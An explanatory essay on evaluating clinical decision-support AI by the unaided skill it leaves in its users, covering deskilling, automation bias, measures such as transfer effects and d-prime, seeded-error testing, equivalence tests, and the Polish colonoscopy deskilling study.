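# Judging decision-support AI by the human skill it leaves behind

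## What does it mean to judge a decision aid by the skill it leaves behind?

Decision support is software that gives advice or a draft to a person who makes the final decision. Clinics have used simple versions for years, such as reminders built from fixed rules, and large language models can now comment on almost any case. Developers and buyers usually judge these systems by how well people perform while using them. Another measure is how well the same people perform later without the system, and above all whether they can still tell when it is wrong.

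A good example is AI Consult, a tool used in Nairobi clinics run by the company Penda Health. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns, provide most primary care in Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how they use the tool. The officer types notes into the electronic record. Each time the officer leaves an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends the record of the visit so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a colour. Green means no concern. Yellow rings a bell that the officer may ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must read and acknowledge before continuing, but can still overrule.

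Michigan Public (2026) reports that an officer named Njeri heard a whoosh through the stethoscope while examining an infant. Njeri credits the tool's double check for the infant's referral to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri calls the sign "something I would have missed on any other day".

Two large studies have tested the tool. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits and found that clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial with 103 officers and 9,691 patients. Officers with the tool kept better notes and recorded more appropriate diagnoses, but the rate of treatment failure, about 2% in both groups, did not differ significantly.

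These results describe care with the tool switched on, which is what a clinic needs to know when deciding whether to use it. They don't show how Njeri would do with the next such infant if the connection were down, or if the tool showed green. Korom and colleagues do report one hint of learning. The share of visits that drew an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% over the study, and they suggest that clinicians had improved their own practice. That may be true, but Penda had also set up the tool to give a red alert when vital signs were missing, so an officer who learned to record them would get fewer alerts without getting any better at hearing a murmur. A few days of testing with the tool off would help distinguish between these explanations.

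Joint accuracy is how often the person and the AI together reach the right answer while the AI is available. Unaided skill is how well a person performs a stated task without the AI or an equivalent. The task must be stated because an officer can be good with ear infections and poor with heart problems. The skill left behind is the difference in later unaided skill between people who used the AI and comparable people who did something else, such as working alone, asking a colleague or using another tool. The choice of comparison changes the answer. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that a simple before-and-after comparison is not enough, because people who never use the AI also gain or lose skill in the meantime.

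Oversight-relevant skill is the part of unaided skill that lets a person notice, diagnose and correct an AI's errors. In the Kenyan trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of red-alert advice and rated 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Spotting those 42 while acting on the good advice among the rest takes oversight-relevant skill. Noticing a problem when the AI shows a green tick also takes this skill, but a review of red alerts can't test that.

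### Losing a skill, never gaining it, and learning it wrong

*Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), a review for people who teach doctors, describes three ways in which AI could damage skill. Deskilling is losing a skill one already had, as when an officer who used to recognise murmurs no longer can after years of AI prompts. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because the AI did the work that would have taught it, which may happen to a graduate who has always had the prompts. Mis-skilling is learning the AI's errors as if they were correct, as when an officer comes to believe from the AI's prompts that a dangerous murmur is harmless.

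Someone who has forgotten a skill needs a refresher, while someone who never learned it needs the original training. Greengrass (2026) points out in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* that the two can look identical on a single unaided test. Greengrass predicts that the difference will show in relearning, since people usually relearn forgotten material faster than they learn new material. Greengrass also argues that seniority offers less protection than one might think, because an experienced clinician who meets an unfamiliar illness is a novice for that illness, and clinicians may most want the AI's help with unfamiliar cases. This hypothesis still needs testing.

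According to *AI as Teammate* (2026), there is not yet any direct evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees. The paper gives a good explanation of why it would be hard to detect: assessments look for deterioration, and a skill that was never acquired cannot deteriorate. Mis-skilling has been directly demonstrated in at least one experiment. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss a study in which medical trainees took advice from a biased AI and then reproduced its bias when they decided alone. The trainees also scored slightly higher on the cases where the AI had been right, so an average over all the cases could easily have hidden the harm.

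Automation bias and over-reliance differ from deskilling because they happen while the AI is in use and don't require any loss of skill. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Over-reliance is accepting AI output more often than its accuracy warrants. A tired officer who can identify the murmur but sees a green tick and moves on shows automation bias, and might have caught the problem with the tool off. A deskilled officer may be suspicious of every alert and still be unable to tell which ones are wrong.

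The short-term problem could well worsen the long-term one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who mostly approve a machine's work get little practice at anything else, and so become less able to do more than approve. It is a position paper, and the evidence that people approve too readily is much stronger than the evidence that doing so reduces their skill over the years.

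### Where the worry comes from

The argument is over forty years old. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial plants and flight decks, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed.

Watching a process does not maintain the skill needed to take it over. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Since physical skills fade without use, a former expert who has spent years watching a screen may now be an inexperienced operator. The ability to diagnose problems suffers too, because people retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they build this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. The operator also has to take over when something has already gone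 wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

Watching is also difficult because nobody can pay attention for much more than half an hour to a display on which hardly anything happens. A worse problem is what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The plant's owners want the operator to judge whether the computer's decisions are right, even though they installed it because it decides better than the operator.

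Not all of this carries over to a clinic, since Njeri examines every patient rather than watching a dial that rarely moves. The claim about manual skill has also held up less well than the rest. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes later aviation research as showing that automation leaves manual skills largely intact but degrades the ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. This is not very reassuring for decision support, where nearly all the work depends on the skills that degrade. The same paper finds little field evidence in medicine beyond one contested observational study of colonoscopy. Bainbridge did remark that an operator who follows advice gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'".

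*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015), a review of decades of experiments, separates performance, which an observer can measure during practice, from learning, which is the lasting change that shows up later and in new situations. The two can move in opposite directions. In a 1968 experiment the review describes, people practised following a target with a joystick, some of them with another person physically guiding their movements. The guided group did better in training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later the unguided group did better, and the guided group was no better than people who had only watched. Similarly, students who practised volume problems one shape at a time solved more of them during practice than students whose problems mixed the shapes, but fewer a week later.

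Learners are poor judges of their own learning. In one survey that Soderstrom and Bjork cite, 93% of students thought that cramming study into one block works better than spacing it out, although spacing works better. Every AI Consult user who answered Penda's survey said that the tool improved the care they gave. They may well have been right, but their answers are weak evidence about the tool's effect on their skill.

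Joystick tasks are very different from decisions made with a pop-up that gives its reasons. Most of these experiments also taught beginners something new, so they bear much more on never-skilling than on deskilling. Help does not always reduce learning, and Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite a study in which people wrote better on their own after practising with AI. But the older research does establish that good performance with help cannot replace a later test without it.

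### Two invented tools

Suppose a clinic is choosing between two tools (the numbers are invented). With tool A, staff reach the right answer in 92% of cases, and after a year of using it they get 70% right without it. With tool B, they reach the right answer in 89% of cases, and after a year they get 80% right without it. A therefore leaves behind less skill than B, by 10 percentage points. To tell whether either tool reduced staff skill compared with having no tool, we would also need a group that worked without one for the year.

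If the tool is available in a share p of cases, and the cases with and without it are equally hard, average accuracy is 0.92p + 0.70(1 − p) with A and 0.89p + 0.80(1 − p) with B. Average accuracy is higher with A when 0.03p > 0.10(1 − p), or when p is above 10/13 (about 77%).

| Share of cases with the tool available | Accuracy with A | Accuracy with B |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91.8% | 88.9% |
| 90% | 89.8% | 88.1% |
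| 77% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 50% | 81.0% | 84.5% |

Outages alone seldom justify choosing B, because the tool would have to be down about a quarter of the time, and nobody would keep such a tool. This remains largely true even if errors during outages do more harm. At 99% availability, an error during an outage would have to do about 30 times as much harm as an ordinary one before B was as good a choice. Some individuals are better off with B, such as an officer who has the tool only 60% of the time because they spend two days in five at another clinic that lacks it.

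The joint accuracy figures already include every AI mistake that users caught during the test. Suppose the AI inside tool A is right in 880 of 1,000 test cases. Staff correct 48 of its 120 errors and spoil 8 of its correct answers, which makes 920 correct, the 92% in the example. B's 89% likewise reflects any advantage its more skilled users had in catching the AI's errors during the test, so crediting B separately for that advantage would count it twice.

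### What the test leaves out

The 92% applies only to one group of people at one time. If the same staff later catch only 12 of the 120 errors, tool A's joint accuracy falls to 88.4%, below B's original 89%, even though the software hasn't changed.

The same fall in joint accuracy can happen without anyone losing skill. Tests of a new tool have to use people who learned their work before it arrived. Clinical officers who had qualified by the start of the Kenyan trial in spring 2025 had begun training by 2021, before ChatGPT and well before AI Consult. Their replacements will have trained with such tools at hand. Bainbridge saw this problem in the control rooms of the time, where former manual operators monitored the automation. The system was "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali et al., 2025) warns of a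 generation of clinicians less prepared to work without AI. In the invented clinic, suppose that reviewers who trained before the tool still catch 40% of the AI's errors, while newcomers catch 10%. Joint accuracy is 90.2% when half the staff are newcomers and 88.4% when all of them are. A study that followed individual reviewers over those years would find no decline in any of them.

Tests can also miss rare failures. A fault that occurs in one case in 10,000 will be absent from about nine in ten test sets of 1,000 cases, and scores on those sets won't show who would have caught it. How much this matters depends on how much harm the fault does and whether any human could have spotted it. A tool that rarely fails also gives its users few failures to learn from. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training.

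A clinic should repeat the joint test every year and act when the number drops, but joint accuracy can hold steady while staff catch a smaller share of the AI's errors. Suppose the developer improves the AI in tool A until it is right in 920 of 1,000 cases, while staff now correct only 8 of its 80 errors and still change 8 right answers to wrong ones. Joint accuracy is 92%, as before, but the share of errors that people catch has fallen from 40% to 10%. It isn't obvious that this is a problem. Patients get the right answer as often as they did, and where an AI alone is more accurate than most of the people checking it, some loss of human skill may be acceptable. But the loss may also go unnoticed until the AI fails in a way that the staff of ten years earlier would have caught. How much joint accuracy, if any, is worth giving up now so that people can still find the AI's errors later, and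 can anyone measure that ability well enough to decide?

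## How is the skill left behind measured?

Measuring the skill a tool leaves behind requires a comparison group. If Penda Health turned AI Consult off for a week and its officers made more mistakes, the increase would show how much the tool had been contributing, but not whether it had weakened their skill. Officers who had lost no skill would also do worse without a useful tool, just as an accountant works worse without a spreadsheet.

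Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, gives formulas for both quantities. The paper concerns people who use AI to check whether claims are true, but the definitions work for other tasks. The tool-removal cost is the difference in performance with and without the AI at one moment. In simplified notation:

TRC(c) = E[Y(c, on) − Y(c, off)]

Here c is the way people practised beforehand, Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and E is the average over people and cases. Everyone has the same history, and only the presence of the tool changes. The transfer effect keeps the test the same and changes the history:

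ETE(c, k) = E[L(c) − L(k)]

L is 1 if a person answers correctly on a later test without the AI, c is practice with the AI, and k is a named activity to compare it with. The later test has to use new cases, because repeated cases may only measure whether people remember the answers. Researchers also have to state how long after practice the test takes place and what other help people may use during it, such as a reference book or a web search.

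In Trattner's example, people who practised with an AI later get 70% right without it. People who practised without AI also get 70%, and people who spent the time on something unrelated get 60%. The tool-removal cost, which is the drop in the AI users' accuracy when they lose the tool, is 20 percentage points. The transfer effect is zero compared with practising alone and +10 points compared with not practising. The AI users learned as much as they would have on their own, and the tool helped them while they had it, so the 20-point drop doesn't show that the AI did damage.

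The gap between people's accuracy with and without the tool can stay the same while they lose skill. Suppose accuracy without the tool falls from 80% to 70% over a year, while accuracy with it falls from 95% to 85% because people have become worse at judging its advice. The gap is 15 points at both the start and the end of the year. The gap can also grow when people's skill hasn't changed. If a developer improves the AI so that accuracy with it rises from 90% to 95%, and accuracy without it stays the same, the gap grows by five points.

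The same measures apply to the two invented tools from earlier. If staff still get 92% right with tool A and 89% with tool B at the end of the year, their scores drop by 22 points when tool A is removed and by 9 points when tool B is removed. The transfer effects depend on the score of a group with no tool, so the table shows them for three possible scores.

| | Later score without the tool | Transfer effect if the no-tool group scores 65% | If it scores 75% | If it scores 85% |
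|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 70% | +5 | −5 | −15 |
| Tool B | 80% | +15 | +5 | −5 |

Even the tool-removal cost is easy to measure badly. Trattner describes a study of 552 US adults who judged health claims. One group saw the AI's answer first, and another judged the claims from the evidence before seeing the answer. Right after practice, accuracy without the AI dropped by 19.4 points in the first group and 27.7 in the second. But everyone did four claims with the AI and then four without it, so tiredness or extra practice may have affected the second four. Trattner therefore does not count either drop as a tool-removal cost. Randomizing which claims came with the AI would have solved the problem.

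### Compared with what, and after how long?

People can learn less with an AI than without one and still learn a good deal. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 US adults puzzles in which they put six objects in order using a set of clues. Everyone worked alone, then had a 20-minute middle phase, then worked alone again. In the middle phase, some people could press a button to reveal one object's position in exchange for a small or large number of points, and others had no button.

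The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose in all three groups, by 1.95 for people with no AI, 1.66 for people with expensive help and 1.32 for people with cheap help. A before-and-after study of the cheap-help group alone would have shown a large improvement, but that group gained 0.63 fewer objects per minute than the group with no AI. The evidence for this gap is weak, since it is significant only in a one-sided test at the 10% level. If the gap is real, people with cheap help gained less skill than they would have without AI, but did not lose any.

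Comparing users with non-users is a worse method, because only random assignment to groups protects against differences in existing skill. People who asked for help later placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, and people who never asked placed 3.86. But those who never asked include 33 people who had a help button and chose not to press it, and they may already have been better at puzzles.

The final phase also came within the hour, so it can't show what anyone would remember a week later. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people answered follow-up questions about a task immediately after finishing it, without the AI. Some of the benefit remained, but the paper is careful to call this "carry over rather than learning" because nobody had to do a new task.

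Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues offer a more general definition, which they call the residual human-state effect. It is the state a person is in after one history of AI use, minus the state the same person would have been in after a stated alternative, at a stated delay:

R(Γ, Γ′; τ) = X(Γ; τ) − X(Γ′; τ)

Γ is the history of interest, Γ′ is the alternative and τ is the time since the interaction ended. X is a list that can include competence, willingness to rely on the AI, learned biases and how well people judge their own performance. The transfer effect is the part of this list that concerns accuracy. Since nobody can live through both histories, a study estimates the average difference between groups. The order of events can also matter. An officer who works alone for a year and then with the tool for a year may end up with different skills from one who does the reverse.

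A study should report how each group changed as well as the gap between them. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on 375 people who firmly believed something false about psychology. Some talked with an AI that argued against the belief, and others had a neutral conversation with an AI. Straight afterwards, belief was about 37 points lower in the first group on a 100-point scale. Two months later the gap was about 21 points. Only 6 points of that narrowing came from belief rising again in the corrected group, so the gap alone would overstate how much the correction had worn off. The other 10 points came from the neutral group, whose belief fell even though nobody had corrected it. Some of that fall may be a statistical artefact, since the researchers had picked each person's strongest misconception. The experiment measured beliefs rather than skills, but the same thing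 could happen in a clinic, where officers with an AI might fall behind because they got worse or because the officers without one kept improving.

### One score can hide the harm

Researchers should report several outcomes, as the experiment with the biased AI shows. Medical trainees who had used the AI went on to repeat its mistakes when working alone. They made errors in 26% of cases of the type the AI had always got wrong, compared with 1% for trainees who had not used it. In other cases, their error rate was about 0%, compared with 2%.

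The same two groups of trainees can rank differently overall depending on the mix of cases in the test. If the dangerous type makes up 10% of cases, the AI group has an error rate of 2.6% and the comparison group 1.9%. If it makes up 5%, the rates are 1.3% and about 2%, and the AI group appears to have benefited.

Differences in skill can also show up in speed. In the puzzle experiment, the three groups were about equally accurate at the end, but people who had received cheap AI help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for those who had worked without AI. In an emergency department, those 20 seconds could matter more than a point or two of accuracy.

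Scores earned with AI are a poor substitute for a later unaided test. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that people with AI did much better while they had it but had no reliable advantage afterwards. Among 97 participants, those who scored higher with the AI tended to score lower without it (a correlation of −0.31). Weaker participants may have relied on the AI more, so this doesn't show that it caused the low scores, but choosing the best reviewers by their scores with the AI could still select the wrong people. The participants' own opinions were a better guide, though an imperfect one. People who felt more successful tended to have done better (a correlation of 0.41), but those who had used the AI rated their unaided work as more successful than the comparison group rated theirs, despite having no reliable advantage. Wu and colleagues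 also found that predicting later unaided speed from speed in the middle phase gave estimates that were too high for people who had used the AI and too low for everyone else.

### Telling skill from suspicion

An unaided accuracy score can also rise without any gain in skill. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed data on 221 medical students who had practised diagnosis with AI advice. One group had also learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right. On a later test without AI, this group got 55.8% right on 30 cases that depended on a hidden sign, while students who had received only advice got 48.0%. However, the correct answer to all 30 was "positive", so a student could do well by saying "positive" more often. The group with feedback did slightly worse on the other 40 cases, and the overall scores were nearly the same. These students may have learned to spot the sign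 or become more inclined to call any case positive.

The sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", distinguishes between these. It needs two numbers. The hit rate is the share of faulty cases that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the reviewer flags by mistake. Then:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. The idea is that every case looks suspicious to some degree, and the reviewer flags those above some threshold. Faulty cases look more suspicious on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. d′ is the distance between their averages, so it measures how well the reviewer can tell faulty cases from sound ones, wherever they set the threshold.

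*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives an example in which simulated reviewers raise false alarms on 5% of sound cases. Without an automated checker, they detect 50.0% of errors, so d′ is 0 + 1.645 = 1.645. With the checker, they detect 91.1%, so d′ is 1.348 + 1.645 = 2.993.

Suppose the reviewers lose the checker and decide to flag anything slightly odd, so that false alarms rise to 20%. They will detect 78.9% of errors instead of 50.0%, but their d′ is still 1.645 because they are no better at telling good work from bad. Flagging more may be a sensible policy during an outage, but a clinic that records only the share of errors caught would mistake the higher detection rate for an improvement in skill.

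In this model, the squared d′ values of independent sources of evidence add up. The reviewers' squared d′ is 2.71 alone and 8.96 with the checker, so the checker contributes 6.25. Gan and Gan suggest also testing the checker by itself on the same cases. If its squared d′ alone is higher than its contribution to the reviewers, either its evidence overlaps with theirs or they aren't using its evidence properly, perhaps because they defer to it. This comparison is one way for an organisation to detect automation bias. The method assumes that the checker gives a graded score rather than a pass or fail, and that sound and faulty cases vary equally in how suspicious they look. The second assumption often needs checking, and researchers have other indices for data that don't fit it.

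### Planting errors

Researchers can calculate d′ only if they know which cases are faulty. In everyday work nobody can be sure, and serious errors may be too rare to build a test from. Researchers can instead plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, in work that has already been checked and test whether a reviewer finds them. Penda could plant a wrong dose or a missed diagnosis in some of a set of visit records that a panel had verified, then ask officers to review the whole set with AI Consult off. This would come closer to testing oversight-relevant skill than asking officers to treat patients alone, because the task is to find a mistake in work that looks finished.

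Airports already measure screeners' skill on a large scale. Software inserts images of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray pictures of real luggage, and many airports retrain screeners who miss too many of them. Screeners who fall below the minimum must pass a test before returning to work. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found such problems in 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags. Screeners who learn to recognise fakes will get good scores without getting better at finding weapons. The airports also judge staff by hit rate, which rises if a screener flags more bags for any reason.

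Better software could fix unrealistic errors. A harder problem is that a seeded test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. A reviewer may find every wrong dose and still miss a plausible diagnosis based on a misread lab result. Test designers can reduce this problem by planting mistakes the AI has actually made. The 42 pieces of unsafe or inappropriate advice from the Kenyan trial would be a good start, although the next version of the model may fail in new ways.

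Seeded tests can also make people look better than they are. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Even with the planted cases, only about 1% of the images showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 images in a single session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session. Evans and colleagues think the main reason is a shift in threshold, since people who rarely see a target become less willing to report one. The formula above gives a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session, but with 50 cases of each kind, that gap could easily be chance.

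A test in which half the records contain errors is a poor guide to how many errors officers will catch on an ordinary day. It may still be a fair way to compare two groups that both take it. An organisation that wants the everyday figure has to plant occasional errors in everyday work and make sure that no planted record affects a real patient.

Researchers can also plant errors in the AI's output while people are using it. In a simulation from PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians did not deal with the errors adequately. The cause may be automation bias rather than a lack of knowledge, and only testing the same physicians without AI could show which.

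### How large does the test have to be?

It has to be larger than most clinics would expect. With 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, Gan and Gan calculate a standard error of about 0.25 for the reviewers whose d′ is 1.645. The usual approximation shows where it comes from. If H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate and φ the height of the bell curve, then:

variance of d′ ≈ H(1 − H) / [100 φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [100 φ(z(F))²]

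For H = 50% and F = 5%, the first term is about 0.016 and the second about 0.045. Their sum is 0.060, so the standard error is the square root of that, 0.25. Most of the uncertainty comes from the clean cases, because 100 of them produce only about five false alarms, and two or three more or fewer would change the estimate a lot. Using 400 clean cases reduces the standard error to 0.16.

With a standard error of 0.25, a reviewer who appears to catch half of all errors might really catch anywhere from a little over 30% to a little under 70%. Measuring a change is harder because both tests contain measurement error. The standard error of the difference between two such tests is about 0.35, so a drop has to reach about 0.7, equivalent to going from catching half of the errors to catching a quarter, before it can be distinguished from chance.

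Longer tests for each person are not very practical. The radiologists in the mammogram study took about three hours to read 100 cases, so 200 cases would take most of a working day, and every retest needs a new set. It makes more sense to pool results from many people and give them different cases. This can show whether a tool reduces a group's skill, but a manager would learn very little about any one reviewer.

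### When a study finds no difference

Small studies will often find no significant difference between people who used an AI and people who didn't, but this doesn't rule out a substantial loss of skill. Suppose the AI group scores 3 points lower on an unaided test, with a 95% confidence interval from 9 points lower to 3 points higher. The difference is not significant, but a loss of 9 points is still compatible with the data.

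In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found 108 articles in a single psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all relied on a non-significant result. Lakens recommends a method from drug research, where companies have to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. Researchers first choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss that large and the other to rule out a gain that large. If both are ruled out, the groups are equivalent for practical purposes. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within those limits gives the same answer.

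In the example, the 90% interval runs from about 8 points lower to 2 points higher. With equivalence limits of 5 points either way, the study has shown neither a difference nor equivalence. In Trattner's study of health claims, 474 of the 552 people returned about eight days after practice to judge new claims without AI answers. The comparison between the two AI groups also showed neither a difference nor equivalence within 5 points. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues therefore use the word "preservation" only for studies that pass an equivalence test.

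Whether an advantage counts as stable depends on the limits set for how much it may change. In the experiment on psychology misconceptions, the AI conversation also beat a textbook passage, by 9.8 points at first and 8.2 points two months later. The 90% interval for the change ran from −4.1 to 7.2 points, so the advantage counts as stable with limits of 7.5 or 10 points but not 5. However, 7.5 points is about three-quarters of the original advantage, so an advantage could count as stable under that limit after most of it had gone. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues report the results for all three limits and conclude only that they detected no change.

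Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for a limit should use the smallest effect that their sample can reliably detect. This is a bad rule for a safety question, because the smaller the sample, the larger the loss that counts as unimportant. It would be better to decide what share of errors reviewers have to catch, then work out how much loss of skill would bring them below it. A hospital that worries only about harm can also skip the test for ruling out gains and test only whether it can rule out a loss above the limit.

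Showing equivalence also requires a large sample. For limits of 0.3 standard deviations, Lakens gives 191 people per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero. The Kenyan trial had 103 officers. A trial of that size with two equal groups could show equivalence only within about 0.6 standard deviations, or 6 points if officers' scores had a standard deviation of 10.

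### A study that could answer the question

A chain of clinics that is about to introduce a tool is well placed to measure the skill the tool leaves behind. Before the rollout, the researchers should name the task, such as finding missed diagnoses and wrong doses in children's records, and write down the largest loss of skill they would accept. They should then test every officer without AI. This baseline makes the later comparison more precise and helps to distinguish officers who lose the skill from those who never had it. The researchers should also recruit officers who qualify after the study starts, so that they can detect never-skilling.

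Clinics then get the tool in random order. Trattner's full design assigns people to one of four activities: an AI that gives its answer first, an AI that shows evidence and asks for a judgement before answering, practice without AI, or an unrelated task. Clinics can't stop their staff from practising medicine, so the comparison group would have to be staff doing their ordinary work without the tool. Gan and Gan propose a staggered rollout in which every team eventually gets the tool and a lottery decides when. Assigning whole clinics rather than individuals makes it less likely that officers with the tool will pass on its advice to colleagues without it. The analysis has to account for changes over time, since an outbreak or a new guideline may affect everyone's performance. The serious drawback of a staggered rollout is that the comparison group disappears once the last clinic has the tool,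 so a six-month rollout will miss a loss of skill that takes two years to appear.

While the tool is in use, researchers should record what people actually practise. One officer may write down a diagnosis before looking at the colour, and another may wait for the colour every time. Without such records, researchers who find no decline can't tell whether the skill lasts without practice or the officers kept practising. Gan and Gan give an example from aviation. The US regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, but its auditor later found that the regulator could not determine how often they did. With good records and repeated tests, researchers can estimate how much skill people retain from one period to the next and how much an hour of practice adds. Separately assigning officers at random to extra training would show whether the training makes up for the lost practice.

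The main test comes after a delay, on new cases, with the tool off and no substitute such as a chatbot on the officer's phone. Trattner suggests waiting 7 to 14 days after a short period of practice, with longer follow-ups for professional use. Half of the officers should get one set of cases at baseline and the other set later, and the rest should get them in the reverse order, so that an easier set isn't mistaken for improvement. Some cases should resemble everyday work, and others should require the same reasoning about an unfamiliar illness. The cases should be simulations or old records, because it would be wrong to withhold a useful tool from real patients for a test. Testing is also a form of practice and may preserve the skill being measured, so Trattner suggests leaving a random part of each group out of the earlier tests.

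In a second session, people should work with the tool on and receive some wrong advice, with separate scores for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time. An officer who accepts all its advice scores 90%. A second officer who accepts 97% of the good advice and corrects 30% of the bad scores 90.3%. Their overall scores are almost identical, but only the second officer provides any oversight. Many experiments can't detect this difference. The helper in the puzzle experiment and the AI in Trattner's health study were always right, so neither study can show whether people became worse at catching an AI's mistakes.

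Finally, the analysis should account for everyone who entered the study. In the health study, 78 of the 552 participants did not come back. If the officers who struggle most without the AI skip the unaided test, the scores of those who remain will make the tool look harmless.

These methods are slow and expensive, and a clinic can learn something from a cheaper comparison of unaided performance before and after it adopts the AI. Gan and Gan consider such comparisons a useful complement, but a drop like the one in a well-known colonoscopy study could come from changes in effort, in the mix of patients or in anything else over the same months, rather than from lost skill.

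## Do clinicians perform worse without AI after working with it?

They may, but the evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Most of it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, which are polyps (growths in the bowel lining) that can turn into cancer. The endoscopist can remove them during the procedure. AI software can analyze the camera's video and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

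The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with fewer bowel cancers, and fewer deaths from them, in the years after the examination. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, think this is probably because a high rate reflects careful inspection. The rate without AI is also some evidence of how well an endoscopist can oversee the software, because when it fails to mark a polyp, they can catch the error only by spotting the polyp unaided.

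### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres acquired polyp-detecting software at the end of 2021. Once installed, the software switched on or off according to the date, so the same endoscopists worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change, to give staff time to get used to the software. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

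The clinicians found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) when working without it afterwards. This is a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period (odds ratio 0.69).

The study does not show that the endoscopists missed more of the most dangerous growths. They found almost the same number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods (0.062 and 0.063), and they found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to be very reassuring.

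Ahmad called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling" in a commentary quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior".

### Was it the AI?

The study also reports that, over the same three months, the endoscopists found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%) on days when the software was on. This is lower than the 28.4% they had achieved before they had any AI, although chance could explain the gap (odds ratio 0.80, interval 0.63 to 1.02).

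The loss from removing the tool is therefore about 3 points, the difference between 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it. The comparison is fairly clean because both groups of patients came in over the same months and AI use depended on the date. However, the 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to 7.5 points. The transfer effect is −6 points if the autumn of 2021 is a fair comparison for the following winter. There is reason to doubt that it is, because even the 25.3% rate with AI was below the autumn rate.

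Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which this system raised detection by about 20% in relative terms, which would take 28.4% to about 34%. If the endoscopists had merely slackened on days without the software, their detection rate on days with it should have reached that level, but it was 25.3%. Either something lowered detection on both kinds of day or the software did little for these doctors. The second explanation is plausible, since many studies of routine practice have found no benefit from such software.

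A change in the patients would have lowered detection both on days with AI and on days without it. The later patients were slightly younger (a median of 59 years, compared with 62), and younger people have fewer adenomas. But age can't explain much of the drop. The endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to fall by almost 30 percentage points to lower the overall rate by 6 points. The medians suggest it fell by only a few points. The later group also included more men, who have more adenomas.

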